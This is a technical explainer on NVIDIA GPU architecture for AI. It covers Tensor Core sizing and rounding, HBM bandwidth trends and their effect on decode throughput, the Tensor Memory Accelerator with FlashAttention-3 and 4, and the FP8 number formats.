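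Small tiles were slower, partly because instructions with 64 rows use only half of the circuits and so never exceeded half the peak on one multiprocessor. Narrow tiles can also be limited by how fast their inputs load. In a 128 × 64 × 16 multiplication in FP16 with both inputs in shared memory, the inputs take up 6,144 bytes. The multiprocessor can read 128 bytes per tick, so loading them takes 48 ticks. The arithmetic is 262,144 operations at 8,192 per tick, which takes 32 ticks, so the Tensor Cores can't exceed two-thirds of their peak. With a 128 × 128 × 16 tile, loading and arithmetic both take 64 ticks. Blackwell also lets two neighbouring multiprocessors work on one tile, each loading half of the second matrix. On narrow tiles, the pair was more than twice as fast as a single multiprocessor.

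In an earlier paper, *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025) report that a Blackwell matrix instruction takes about 11 clock cycles whatever its tile size. They may have measured only how long the chip takes to start the instruction, since a 256 × 256 × 16 multiplication needs at least 128 cycles to finish on two multiprocessors at full speed. Chen and Patel found that wider tiles took longer, as expected.

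Tensor Cores also round differently from ordinary arithmetic units. A standard unit rounds correctly after every addition, which needs extra circuitry. A Tensor Core aligns several products with the largest one, cuts off any bits that extend too far to the right, and adds the rest in one step. NVIDIA doesn't publish the details, but Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) worked them out in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*. They fed the chips specially chosen numbers, built software models of the rounding, and corrected the models until they matched the hardware bit for bit on large sets of random inputs.

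With FP16 inputs and FP32 results, the V100 adds four products at a time and keeps 23 bits after the binary point. The A100 adds eight and keeps 24, and the H100 and B200 add 16 and keep 25. The same matrix multiplication can therefore give slightly different answers on different generations. The result can also depend on which factors were multiplied, even when their product is the same. For example, 1.5 × 1.5 and 1 × 2.25 both equal 2.25, but on the V100, adding two products of 2⁻²³ changes the total only in the first case, because the hardware keeps one more bit there.

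Such differences are tiny in FP16, but they were much larger when NVIDIA introduced FP8. The H100's FP8 Tensor Cores keep only 13 bits after the binary point, even when the output is FP32, so they drop any product smaller than about 1/8,192 of the largest number in the sum. To protect accuracy in training, programs have to move the running totals to the ordinary cores at regular intervals, which takes time. NVIDIA fixed this in the B200, which keeps 25 bits for FP8 as well.

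### What larger Tensor Cores can still add

Better instructions can save only a limited amount of additional energy. By Dally's figures, removing all the overhead of the FP16 matrix instruction would reduce its total energy from 140 to 110 picojoules, so the chip could do at most 27% more arithmetic with the same energy. Each Blackwell instruction does thousands of times more arithmetic than the one in his table, so fetching and decoding it must already take almost no energy per multiply-add. Larger tiles still reduce data movement, but this mostly helps the Tensor Cores reach their peak throughput rather than raising it.

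A fully specialised circuit would not save much more either. The Stanford slides describe a dedicated matrix unit in Xavier, an NVIDIA chip for cars, as about twice as efficient as the V100's matrix instruction. Some of that advantage comes from switching off multipliers when an input is zero.

Dense FP16 speed rose 18-fold from the V100 to the B200. The number of Tensor Cores fell slightly and the clock rate rose by about a fifth, so nearly all of the gain came from making each Tensor Core 16 times as large. Larger Tensor Cores also explain the nearly eightfold gain from the V100 to the H100.

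The first Tensor Cores needed almost no extra transistors, but larger ones need more. The V100 was about six times as fast as the P100 in FP16 with only 38% more transistors (21.1 billion against 15.3 billion). The B200 is 2.3 times as fast as the H100 but has 2.6 times as many transistors, spread over two dies. Dettmers is right that such a large speedup from so few extra transistors happened only once. Later gains depended mainly on how many transistors NVIDIA could fit in a GPU, and that number kept growing after 2018.

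Rubin has 336 billion transistors, 62% more than the B200, and its 78% gain in FP16 comes from having more Tensor Cores and a higher clock rate. But its dense FP8 peak is 17.5 PFLOP/s, 3.5 times the 5 PFLOP/s that NVIDIA lists for Blackwell. Both figures are for the same number format, so neither shorter numbers nor the extra transistors can fully explain the gain. NVIDIA seems to have devoted a larger share of the chip to low-precision arithmetic. That share can keep growing for a while, but it has a limit because the chip also needs room for memory and for a model's other operations.

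Larger units can also waste work on small matrices. If the hardware processes 128 rows at a time, a matrix with 130 rows needs a second pass for the last two, which wastes almost half of the arithmetic. NVIDIA avoided making this worse in Rubin by extending K, the dimension along which the Tensor Core adds up products, instead of M or N, the dimensions of the result. When a developer splits a model across many GPUs, each GPU often computes a smaller block of results, but each result is still a long sum. A multiplication that takes four steps along K on Blackwell takes two on Rubin.

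## High-bandwidth memory (HBM)

Larger Tensor Cores help only if the chip can supply them with data, and most of a large model's data is in HBM. An HBM stack has up to 16 thin dies of DRAM, the ordinary main memory of computers, on top of a base die that passes data in and out. Thousands of vertical wires, called through-silicon vias, connect the dies. The stack is a few millimetres from the processor, and both are mounted on an interposer, a sheet of silicon with much finer wiring than a circuit board. The finer wiring leaves room for 1,024 data connections per stack, or 2,048 in HBM4, the newest version, compared with 64 for an ordinary memory module.

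A stack's bandwidth in bytes per second is its number of connections times the bits per second each one carries, divided by eight. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, Google DeepMind, 2026) compares an HBM4 stack with a module of DDR5, the standard memory in servers, both running at 6.4 gigabits per second per connection. The stack has 32 times as many connections, so it delivers 32 times the bandwidth (1,638 GB/s against 51 GB/s), but it uses only 3.3 times the power (40 watts against 12). HBM4 therefore uses about 3 picojoules per bit, and DDR5 about 29.

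The saving comes largely from the short distance. Sending a bit means charging a wire, and a longer wire takes more charge. Short wires also distort the signal less, so the circuits at each end can be simpler. HBM reduces the problem of distance that Dettmers starts from, but doesn't remove it. At 3 picojoules per bit, fetching one 16-bit number takes about 49 picojoules, more than 30 times what Dally gives for a 16-bit multiply-add on a much older process.

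### From the P100 to Rubin

The last three columns of this table show how many dense operations each GPU can do in the time it takes to read one byte from HBM. The bandwidths come from Del Sozzo and colleagues for the P100, the reseller Exxact for the A100, the cloud company Verda for the B200 and B300, and NVIDIA for the rest.

| GPU | HBM version | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | FP16 operations per byte | FP8 operations per byte | FP4 operations per byte |
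|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | HBM2 | 16 | 0.73 | 29 | – | – |
| V100 (2017) | HBM2 | 16, later 32 | 0.90 | 139 | – | – |
| A100 (2020) | HBM2e | 80 | 2.0 | 156 | – | – |
| H100 (2022) | HBM3 | 80 | 3.35 | 295 | 591 | – |
| H200 (2023) | HBM3e | 141 | 4.8 | 206 | 412 | – |
| B200 (2024) | HBM3e | 180 | 7.7 | 292 | 584 | 1,169 |
| B300 (2025) | HBM3e | 270 | 7.7 | 292 | 584 | 1,753 |
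| Rubin (2026) | HBM4 | 288 | 19.2 | 208 | 911 | 1,823 |

The A100 row is for the 80 GB model. The B200 and B300 rows use the peak figures for NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers, which are about 10% lower than those for its rack systems.

The ratio of 16-bit speed to memory bandwidth jumped most with the first Tensor Cores and has changed much less since. It peaked at 295 operations per byte on the H100 and has fallen to 208 on Rubin, which has 2.5 times the bandwidth of the B200 but only 1.8 times the 16-bit speed. Between the V100 and Rubin, 16-bit speed grew 32-fold and bandwidth 21-fold.

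Rubin can do 1,823 FP4 operations per byte, 13 times the V100's figure for FP16, but much of that increase arises because a byte holds two FP4 numbers and only half of an FP16 number. A fairer measure is the number of tokens a GPU must process each time it reads the weights to keep its arithmetic units busy. This is the ratio in the table times the bytes per number, divided by two. The B200 needs about 292 tokens in FP16, FP8 and FP4. Rubin needs 208 in FP16 but 456 in FP8 and FP4. Arithmetic has therefore still outgrown memory bandwidth in the formats NVIDIA designed Rubin for, by about 56% in one generation.

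### How fast a 70-billion-weight model can write

If a model uses all its weights for every token, its maximum decode speed for one user with a short text is the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight, so an H200, with 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth, can generate at most 4,800 / 140 ≈ 34 tokens a second.

Compressing the weights raises this limit. Four-bit formats store a shared multiplier for each small group of weights. With one 8-bit multiplier per 16 weights, the average is 4.5 bits per weight, and the model takes up 39.4 GB. The table gives the limits for the H200, the bandwidth of 8 TB/s listed in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*, and Rubin.

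| Weights | Size | 4.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits each | 140 GB | 34 tokens/s | 57 tokens/s | 137 tokens/s |
| 4.5 bits each | 39.4 GB | 122 tokens/s | 203 tokens/s | 488 tokens/s |

### More users and longer texts

With B users, the GPU reads the W bytes of weights once per step, plus a KV cache of K bytes for each user, so the limit becomes

total tokens per second = B × bandwidth / (W + B × K)

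For the cache, Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give this formula for 16-bit storage:

K = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × 2 bytes

The first 2 is there because keys and values are stored separately, and a key-value head is one set of keys and values within a layer. Llama 2-70B has 80 layers, each with eight key-value heads of size 128, so every token adds 328 KB to the cache. The cache takes 1.3 GB for a text of 4,096 tokens and 42.9 GB for one of 131,072 tokens, which is more than the compressed weights take.

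The 16-bit model leaves 1 GB free on an H200, too little for even one user with 4,096 tokens. With 4.5-bit weights and a 16-bit cache, about 100 GB is free, which gives the following limits.

| Users | Tokens of text per user | Data read per step | Tokens/s per user | Total tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 40.7 GB | 118 | 118 |
| 75 | 4,096 | 140 GB | 34 | 2,571 |
| 1 | 131,072 | 82.3 GB | 58 | 58 |
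| 2 | 131,072 | 125 GB | 38 | 77 |

Seventy-five users fill the H200's memory. Together they get 22 times as many tokens per second as a single user would, although each user's text appears less than a third as fast. The chip's 16-bit arithmetic could handle roughly 7,000 tokens a second, so memory is still the limit even with 75 users. With long texts, only two users fit, and batching gains almost nothing.

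Without shared keys and values, Llama 2-70B's cache for the long text would be 343 GB. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, goes further by storing keys and values together in compressed form, which Patel and Singh say reduces the cache about tenfold compared with the original design.

The trend toward mixture-of-experts models makes batching less effective. Each layer of these models has many blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but each expert receives only one token in 32 on average, so keeping a B200's arithmetic units busy takes a batch of about 9,300 tokens instead of 292. Developers therefore spread the experts over many GPUs and pool the requests, which puts more load on the connections between the GPUs.

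### The H200 as a natural experiment

SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* lists the same peak FP8 throughput for the H200 as for the H100, but 76% more memory and 43% more memory bandwidth. It describes the H200's decode speed per chip as materially better at a similar rental price, which suggests that memory, rather than arithmetic, was limiting decoding on the H100.

In its H200 datasheet, NVIDIA (2023) reported preliminary measurements for Llama 2-70B on a single GPU, with prompts of about 2,000 tokens and answers of 128. The H200 had 1.9 times the throughput of the H100. This speedup exceeds the 43% gain in bandwidth because the H200 handled 32 requests at a time, compared with eight on the H100.

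The roofline model can account for the result fairly well. To fit on an H100, the model being served must use about 8 bits per weight, or 70 GB. With a 16-bit cache, each decode step takes at least 22.5 milliseconds for eight users on the H100 and 19.2 milliseconds for 32 users on the H200, so decode throughput should rise 4.7-fold. Higher bandwidth contributes a factor of 1.4 and the larger batch a factor of 3.3. Prefill gets no faster because it depends on arithmetic speed, and the test's long prompts and short answers made it a large part of the work. Assuming, plausibly, that prefill runs at 60% of the chip's peak, the predicted overall gain is 1.9-fold.

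The experiment is imperfect because capacity and bandwidth changed together and the chip's seller ran the test. Still, it shows that upgrading memory alone can nearly double a GPU's useful output, and a workload with short prompts and long answers would probably have gained more. NVIDIA repeated the approach with the B300, which has about 50% more memory than the B200 but the same bandwidth and the same FP16 and FP8 speed. The B300 also has faster FP4 arithmetic, but SemiAnalysis considers the extra memory more important for serving models.

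### The case that memory and interconnect limit inference

Ma and Patterson argue that the industry builds the wrong kind of chip for decode. It builds processors as large as the factory can make, with enormous arithmetic throughput and as many HBM stacks as will fit around them. They list recent trends that increase demand for memory, including mixture-of-experts models, longer texts, and reasoning models that write thousands of tokens before they answer. Of the trends they consider, only diffusion, which produces a whole output at once and then refines it repeatedly, mainly increases demand for arithmetic.

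They also note that the 64-bit speed of NVIDIA's GPUs grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while bandwidth grew 17-fold, and they expect the gap to keep widening. This is a weak example because AI developers hardly use 64-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits, the gap was similar up to 2022 but is narrower on Rubin. The prediction holds better for FP8 and FP4.

Their second complaint is about delays between chips. When several GPUs share a model, they exchange results many times per token, and in decode the messages are small. Eight H200s sharing the 16-bit model with 70 billion weights can read the weights in 3.6 milliseconds. They usually exchange results twice in each of the 80 layers, so if an exchange takes 5 microseconds, the delays add 0.8 milliseconds per token. Eight Rubin GPUs could read the weights in 0.9 milliseconds, so the same delays would nearly double the time. Faster links would barely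 help, because nearly all of the 5 microseconds is waiting. One user's message is only about 16 KB and takes around a hundredth of a microsecond to transmit.

Ma and Patterson propose four remedies. The first is high-bandwidth flash, which stacks the flash memory used in solid-state drives the way HBM stacks DRAM. They estimate that one stack could hold 512 GB, compared with 48 GB for an HBM4 stack, at the same read bandwidth of 1,638 GB/s. But flash wears out with repeated writing, takes microseconds to respond, and could use twice the power. It would suit weights and reference texts that rarely change, while the KV cache would have to stay in DRAM. Reading a full stack would also take about 0.3 seconds, so a model that filled it and used every weight for every token would generate only about three tokens a second. High-bandwidth flash makes more sense for mixture-of-experts models, which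 read a small part of their weights per token when they serve few users.

Another remedy is to put processors close to the memory. Engineers have tried for decades to build them into the memory dies, which can provide five to ten times the usual bandwidth per watt. Ma and Patterson reject this for large language models because processors on dies optimised for storage are slow, and because software would have to split the model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely need to communicate. Putting the processors on separate dies near the memory provides only two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt, but each piece can be about a thousand times larger.

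Their third proposal, 3D stacking, is one way to do this. Putting computing circuits in the base die of an HBM stack would keep the same bandwidth but cut power by a factor of two to three, because data would travel a shorter distance. A custom stack with more vertical connections could also raise the bandwidth. Heat is the main difficulty, since a stack has less surface to cool than separate chips. But decode needs so little arithmetic that the processors could run at low speed and voltage.

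To reduce the delays between chips, they recommend switches that add up results on the way, networks in which messages pass through fewer switches, and chips that keep small incoming messages in on-chip memory.

The paper is a research agenda with rough estimates and no prototypes, and its argument applies only to decode. Arithmetic still limits prefill and most of training, so a chip with far less arithmetic hardware would be cheaper for decode but worse at nearly everything else. Ma and Patterson note that prefill and decode often run on different servers already, which makes specialised decode chips more practical.

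### How much further HBM can go

Only the switch to HBM from the older graphics memory, GDDR, fits the label "one-off". According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the P100 had 2.2 times the bandwidth of the best GDDR-based datacenter GPU of the previous generation. Later versions of HBM raised bandwidth another 26-fold by Rubin. The number of stacks per GPU doubled, the number of connections per stack doubled, and signalling on each connection became 6.6 times faster. Nearly all of this increase came after the V100, and so after the date when Dettmers says GPUs peaked. However, the price per unit of HBM bandwidth rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025.

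Faster signalling is getting harder. NVIDIA originally planned 13 TB/s for Rubin and had raised the target to 22.2 TB/s by January 2026, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* (2026). That required about 10.8 gigabits per second on each connection. The company lowered its target in October, as Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. It now lists 19.2 TB/s, which works out at 9.4 gigabits per second on each connection. This is slightly below the maximum of 9.8 that Ma and Patterson give for the previous version, HBM3e, so the improvement over Blackwell came mostly from doubling the interface width.

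Widening the memory interface or adding stacks takes space along the edges of the processor, where HBM connects. Doubling the length of each side of a chip gives four times the area for arithmetic but only twice the edge for memory connections. Packages with several processor dies have more total edge, which is partly how NVIDIA went from five active stacks on the H100 to eight on Blackwell.

Taller stacks increase capacity without adding bandwidth, because all the dies share the same connections to the processor. HBM4 allows 64 GB per stack (16 dies of 4 GB each) and Rubin's stacks hold 36 GB, so capacity can still grow, but each extra die makes a stack harder to manufacture and cool. DRAM capacity per die is also growing more slowly. Ma and Patterson write that the latest fourfold increase will take more than ten years, whereas earlier ones took three to six.

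Cost may keep NVIDIA from using even the tallest HBM stacks now available. *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) describes a move from 12 dies per stack to eight in the next version of Rubin. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* mentions designs with as little as 192 GB, a third less than Rubin has now. If these reports are right, capacity per GPU could fall for a generation while bandwidth holds steady or rises.

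Power is probably the firmest limit on HBM bandwidth. At Ma and Patterson's figure of 41 GB/s per watt, reading Rubin's memory at full speed takes about 470 watts. Doubling the bandwidth at the same energy per bit would take 940 watts, and much of that power would turn into heat in and around the DRAM, which loses its stored charge faster when hot. HBM can therefore keep improving at its past rate only if the energy per bit keeps falling. 3D stacking is the most direct way to reduce it, because it shortens the paths that data travels.

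### Keeping the model on the chip

The alternative is to avoid off-chip memory. Processors already contain SRAM, a faster memory made from the same transistors as their logic, and some companies have built AI chips that rely on it. Wccftech lists the Groq 3 LPU at 150 TB/s of SRAM bandwidth, nearly eight times what Rubin gets from HBM, and 1.2 PFLOP/s in FP8. At its peak, the chip does only eight operations per byte read from memory, compared with Rubin's 911, and this low ratio suits decode very well.

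SRAM's main drawback is its limited capacity. An SRAM cell normally needs six transistors per bit, so the chip's 500 MB takes about 24 billion of its 98 billion transistors. Holding a 70-billion-weight model in 8 bits would take 140 of these chips, with no room left for the KV cache. Together they would have as many transistors as 41 Rubin GPUs. Cerebras and Groq both started with SRAM-only designs, but according to Ma and Patterson, both later had to add external DRAM because language models became too large for their chips.

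NVIDIA now sells racks of Groq chips, whose fast SRAM supplements HBM instead of replacing it, to work alongside Rubin. NVIDIA projects up to 35 times more throughput per megawatt from the combination on models with trillions of weights, but this figure is for the whole system, so it gives little indication of how much of the gain would come from SRAM.

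## The Tensor Memory Accelerator (TMA)

Before a Tensor Core can multiply data from HBM, the GPU has to copy the data into a multiprocessor's shared memory. On the V100, each thread calculated the address of its piece of data, loaded the piece into registers, and then stored it in shared memory. A thread can move at most 16 bytes at a time, so a 16 KB tile of 128 × 64 FP16 numbers needs 1,024 copies. During the transfer, the data occupy up to 4,096 registers, a sixteenth of the multiprocessor's total. Calculating the addresses also uses instructions that could have gone to the model's arithmetic.

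The A100 removed part of this cost with an asynchronous copy instruction. According to NVIDIA's *Asynchronous Data Copies*, the instruction copies 4, 8 or 16 bytes into shared memory without using registers for the data, and the thread can do other work during the copy. But the threads still had to calculate every address and loop over the whole tile, as NVIDIA explained when it introduced the H100. The TMA is a separate hardware unit that does both jobs, so one instruction can copy a whole tile.

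### How a copy works

A typical copy from HBM to shared memory goes as follows:

1. The CPU prepares a descriptor of the array. It records the number format, the array's size in up to five dimensions, the distance in memory between rows, and the shape of a tile. One descriptor can usually serve many copies, according to MLC's *Async Data Movement*.
2. The GPU program sets up a barrier in shared memory, which lets threads wait until the data are ready.
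3. One thread issues the copy. It supplies the tile's starting coordinates, its destination and the number of bytes to expect, which is 16,384 for the tile above. The thread is then free to do other work.
4. The TMA calculates the addresses and moves the data. If the tile extends past the edge of the array, the TMA fills the extra space with zeros, so programmers don't need separate code for the edges.
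5. The barrier opens once all the bytes have arrived and all the participating threads have checked in. On the H100, waiting threads can sleep until then. On the A100, they had to keep checking.

The TMA can also rearrange a tile while writing it to shared memory. Shared memory consists of 32 banks that each deliver four bytes per clock tick, and access slows down when threads need different data from the same bank. Spreading each column of the tile over several banks avoids these conflicts.

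Several multiprocessors often need the same data. If four of them compute a 2 × 2 arrangement of result tiles, each needs one tile from the first matrix and one from the second. Loading these separately takes eight reads, even though only four of the tiles are different. With multicast, the TMA reads each tile once and delivers it to both multiprocessors that need it, which halves the reads. NVIDIA warns that multicast may be much slower on chips other than Hopper, though Colfax Research's *CUTLASS Tutorial* shows how to use it on Blackwell too.

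### Loading and computing at the same time

Because one thread can request all the data, programmers can divide the threads by job, an approach called warp specialization. One warp loads tiles into a few buffers in shared memory, while other warps run the Tensor Cores on the tiles that have arrived. When they finish with a buffer, they signal the loading warp to refill it. NVIDIA's *Hopper Tuning Guide* (2025) lists warp specialization among the TMA's main advantages. The H100 also lets the loading threads give up registers to the computing threads, which need them to hold results.

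Suppose one H100 multiprocessor is computing a 128 × 256 block of results in FP16. At each step, it loads a 128 × 64 tile and a 64 × 256 tile, 48 KB in total, and multiplies them. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) puts the chip's total cache bandwidth at 12 TB/s. If both tiles are already in the 50 MB cache, the multiprocessor's share of that bandwidth can deliver them in about 540 nanoseconds. Multiplying them takes about 560 nanoseconds at peak speed.

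```
Taking turns: 3 × (540 + 560) = 3,300 ns
Load      [ 1 ]     [ 2 ]     [ 3 ]
Multiply       [ 1 ]     [ 2 ]     [ 3 ]

Overlapping: 540 + 3 × 560 = 2,220 ns
Load      [ 1 ][ 2 ][ 3 ]
Multiply       [ 1 ][ 2 ][ 3 ]
```

Over a long multiplication, the Tensor Cores are busy 51% of the time if loading and computing take turns, and nearly all the time if they overlap. Overlapping can't make up for slow memory, though. If every tile had to come from HBM, loading would take about 1,900 nanoseconds per step, and the Tensor Cores would be idle about 70% of the time even with perfect overlap.

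The TMA contributes less than this comparison suggests, because older GPUs could also overlap the two jobs. They switched to another warp while one waited for data, and the A100 could also copy data asynchronously. Published speedups often reflect other changes as well as the TMA. PyTorch's *Deep Dive on the Hopper TMA Unit for FP8 GEMMs* (2024) reports matrix multiplication 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as NVIDIA's standard library, but the new program used FP8 and the library used FP16. The smaller format alone could double the speed.

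### FlashAttention-3 on the H100

Attention is harder to speed up than ordinary matrix multiplication because it has two multiplications with a softmax between them. A simple program writes the full table of scores to HBM after the first multiplication and reads it back for the next step. For a text of 131,072 tokens, that table takes 34 GB in FP16 per head (one of the parallel attention calculations in a layer). FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids storing the table in HBM by processing the scores in tiles and keeping them on the chip.

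FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% of the H100's FP16 peak, while well-optimised matrix multiplication reached 80 to 90%. FlashAttention-3, by Shah and colleagues, used the TMA, specialised warps and Hopper's new matrix instructions to reach up to 740 TFLOP/s, or 75% of the peak. It was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 in the forward pass, which computes the model's output, and 1.5 to 1.75 times as fast in the backward pass. In FP8, the forward pass came close to 1,200 TFLOP/s, about 60% of the higher FP8 peak.

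Much of the work went into overlapping the softmax, which needs an exponential for every score, with the matrix arithmetic. The H100 can do 256 matrix operations in the time it takes to compute one exponential. With a head size of 128, attention needs 512 matrix operations per score, so the exponentials take half as long as the matrix arithmetic. If the two ran one after the other, the Tensor Cores would be busy at most two-thirds of the time.

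FlashAttention-3 overlaps them in two ways. Two groups of threads alternate, so that one computes its softmax while the other uses the Tensor Cores. In one test, this raised the speed from 570 TFLOP/s to between 620 and 640. Each group also starts computing the scores for its next tile before it has finished with the current one, which Shah and colleagues call pipelining. They then removed pipelining and warp specialization one at a time:

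| Version | TFLOP/s | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Complete FlashAttention-3 | 661 | 67% |
| Without pipelining | 582 | 59% |
| Without specialised warps | 570 | 58% |

Specialised warps, the technique most closely tied to the TMA, therefore made the program 16% faster, and pipelining made it 14% faster. The comparison doesn't include a version without the TMA. FlashAttention-2 was slow partly because it used the A100's matrix instructions, so the TMA doesn't explain all of FlashAttention-3's speedup over it. Software was also slow to use the new hardware. FlashAttention-3 came out in July 2024, more than two years after NVIDIA introduced the H100.

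### Tensor memory and FlashAttention-4

The TMA and Blackwell's tensor memory do different jobs despite their similar names. The TMA copies inputs into shared memory, and the Tensor Cores write their results to tensor memory. Each multiprocessor's tensor memory has 128 rows and 512 columns of 32-bit numbers. *MpFA* (2026) shows that attention fills this space quickly, because two tiles of scores and two tiles of output, each 128 columns wide, take up all of it.

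Keeping results out of the registers makes it easier to run matrix arithmetic and softmax at the same time. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) redesigned the program around this overlap. In the forward pass, two groups of 128 threads compute softmax, a third corrects earlier results, and a fourth drives the Tensor Cores and the TMA.

They found that matrix arithmetic was no longer the only limit. A B200 multiprocessor does 8,192 matrix operations per tick in 16-bit formats, twice as many as on the H100. But it still computes only 16 exponentials per tick, and its shared memory still delivers 128 bytes. For a 128 × 128 tile of scores with a head size of 128, the two multiplications in the forward pass take

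4 × 128³ / 8,192 = 1,024 ticks

and the exponentials take

128² / 16 = 1,024 ticks

On the H100, the same matrix multiplications took 2,048 ticks, so the exponentials took half as long as the multiplications there and now take equally long. The backward pass has five multiplications and depends more on shared memory. The table gives the minimum number of ticks each resource needs.

| Resource on the B200 | Forward pass | Backward pass | Backward pass, paired multiprocessors |
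|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix arithmetic | 1,024 | 2,560 | 2,560 |
| Exponentials | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Shared memory | 768 | 3,328 | 2,688 |

According to the paper's introduction, exponentials and shared-memory traffic take 25 to 60% longer than matrix multiplication. But the paper's cycle counts show no excess in the forward pass and a 30% excess in the backward pass, which falls to 5% when multiprocessors are paired to share the loading.

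For the forward pass, Zadouri and colleagues computed 10 to 25% of the exponentials on the ordinary cores, in parallel with the dedicated unit. The program works with powers of two and splits each exponent into a whole number and a fraction, f. The whole number only changes the exponent bits of the result. For the fraction, their blog post, also called *FlashAttention-4*, gives the approximation

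2^f ≈ 1 + 0.6951f + 0.2276f² + 0.0771f³

For f = 0.5, this gives 1.4141 instead of 1.4142. The error is at most about 0.009%, while rounding the result to BF16 can add an error of 0.39%, so the approximation barely reduces accuracy. Moving a quarter of the exponentials to the ordinary cores would cut the dedicated unit's time from 1,024 to 768 ticks.

FlashAttention-4 also reduces the softmax's rescaling work. To avoid overflow, the program subtracts the largest score so far before computing each exponential. Normally, it must rescale all the earlier results whenever a larger score appears. FlashAttention-4 rescales them only when the correction would exceed a factor of 256, and the final division cancels any scaling that remains.

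With these changes, attention reached up to 1,613 TFLOP/s on the B200, or 71% of the chip's peak. That was 1.1 to 1.3 times the speed of version 9.13 of cuDNN, NVIDIA's own library. Newer versions of cuDNN use many of the same techniques and are about as fast. The best speed was 2.2 times that of FlashAttention-3 on the H100. This nearly matched the increase in peak speed between the two chips, but it required a new algorithm.

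Later work has reduced both bottlenecks. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) stores some partial gradients in BF16 instead of FP32, which lowers the estimated shared-memory time in the backward pass to 2,432 ticks, less than the matrix time. In the B300, NVIDIA doubled the rate of computing exponentials to 32 per tick (*FLAMIA*, 2026) but left the sizes of shared memory and tensor memory unchanged.

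Lower precision makes the imbalance worse again. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) identifies softmax as the bottleneck once the matrix products get faster. If both multiplications ran at the B200's full FP4 speed, they would take 256 ticks per tile. The exponentials would still take 1,024, so the Tensor Cores would be busy at most a quarter of the time unless the ordinary cores computed some of the exponentials. On the B300, which has faster FP4 arithmetic and faster exponentials, the limit would be a third.

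### How much the TMA can still add

The TMA reduces the time that the arithmetic units spend waiting but doesn't make them faster. A program that already reaches 80% of the peak can therefore run at most 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as fast with better overlap. Dettmers's description of a one-off gain fits the TMA better than it fits Tensor Cores or HBM, because a better copying unit can't speed up a program that has already hidden all its loading time.

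Large matrix multiplications are close to that point. They already run at 80 to 90% of the H100's peak, so they could speed up by at most 11 to 25%, and some of the remaining loss comes from the chip's power limit rather than from loading. Loading has to improve again on each new chip because faster Tensor Cores need data sooner, but this only preserves the share of the peak that programs already reach.

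Attention has slightly more room for speedup, up to 1.33 times on the H100 and 1.4 times on the B200 in the forward pass. The TMA probably can't provide much of this speedup, because exponentials and shared-memory traffic are the tighter limits. During decode, the TMA can help a program use the full HBM bandwidth with only a few threads, but it can't raise the bandwidth.

The TMA is least suited to irregular workloads, which often have the most to gain. It works best with a few large copies from a regular grid, and NVIDIA suggests the A100's older copy instruction for small or irregular transfers. In a multi-dimensional array, the distance between rows must be a multiple of 16 bytes. A row of three 32-bit numbers takes 12 bytes, so the programmer has to pad it with four more, which increases the array's size by a third.

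Mixture-of-experts models are awkward for TMA because each expert receives a different number of tokens. A program can edit descriptors on the GPU to handle arrays of different sizes, but it needs extra synchronisation before using them. Uneven work also leaves some multiprocessors idle while others finish, which faster copying doesn't fix. Attention has the same problem because later tokens have more earlier tokens to process. Zadouri and colleagues changed the software to start the longest jobs first, which made attention 4 to 14% faster on an H200.

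## Eight-bit arithmetic (FP8)

Compared with 16-bit formats, FP8 halves the data that HBM and the TMA move and doubles the speed of the Tensor Cores. Baseten's *GPU Architecture Generations* lists the H100's dense peak as 1,979 TFLOP/s in FP8 and 989 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. But eight bits can represent at most 256 different values, too few to cover the numbers in a language model without software support.

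*FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic et al., 2022), a joint paper from NVIDIA, Arm and Intel, defined two versions of FP8, E4M3 and E5M2. The format names give the number of exponent (E) and mantissa (M) bits.

| | E4M3 | E5M2 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, exponent and fraction bits | 1, 4, 3 | 1, 5, 2 | 1, 5, 10 |
| Largest value | 448 | 57,344 | 65,504 |
| Smallest value at full precision | 0.0156 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
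| Smallest positive value | 0.00195 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Next number above 1 | 1.125 | 1.25 | 1.00098 |
| Gap between neighbours near 100 | 8 | 16 | 0.0625 |

E5M2 is FP16 with eight fraction bits removed. E4M3 gains range by departing from the usual conventions: it has no code for infinity and reserves only one bit pattern (with either sign) for invalid results. This frees seven more values, from 256 to 448, above what would otherwise be a maximum of 240.

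Micikevicius and colleagues recommended E4M3 for weights and activations, which the forward pass uses, and E5M2 for the gradients in the backward pass. Gradients vary more in size, and many are tiny, so they need range more than precision. E5M2 covers 32 powers of two, compared with 18 for E4M3.

### Scale factors

Even E5M2's range can't cover every number in a model, so software multiplies the numbers by a scale factor before rounding them and divides the result by the same factor after the matrix multiplication. The factor is usually the format's maximum divided by the largest absolute value present. FP16 loss scaling is similar, but it skips the update when a number overflows. FP8 overflows too often for that, so software caps the numbers at the format's maximum instead.

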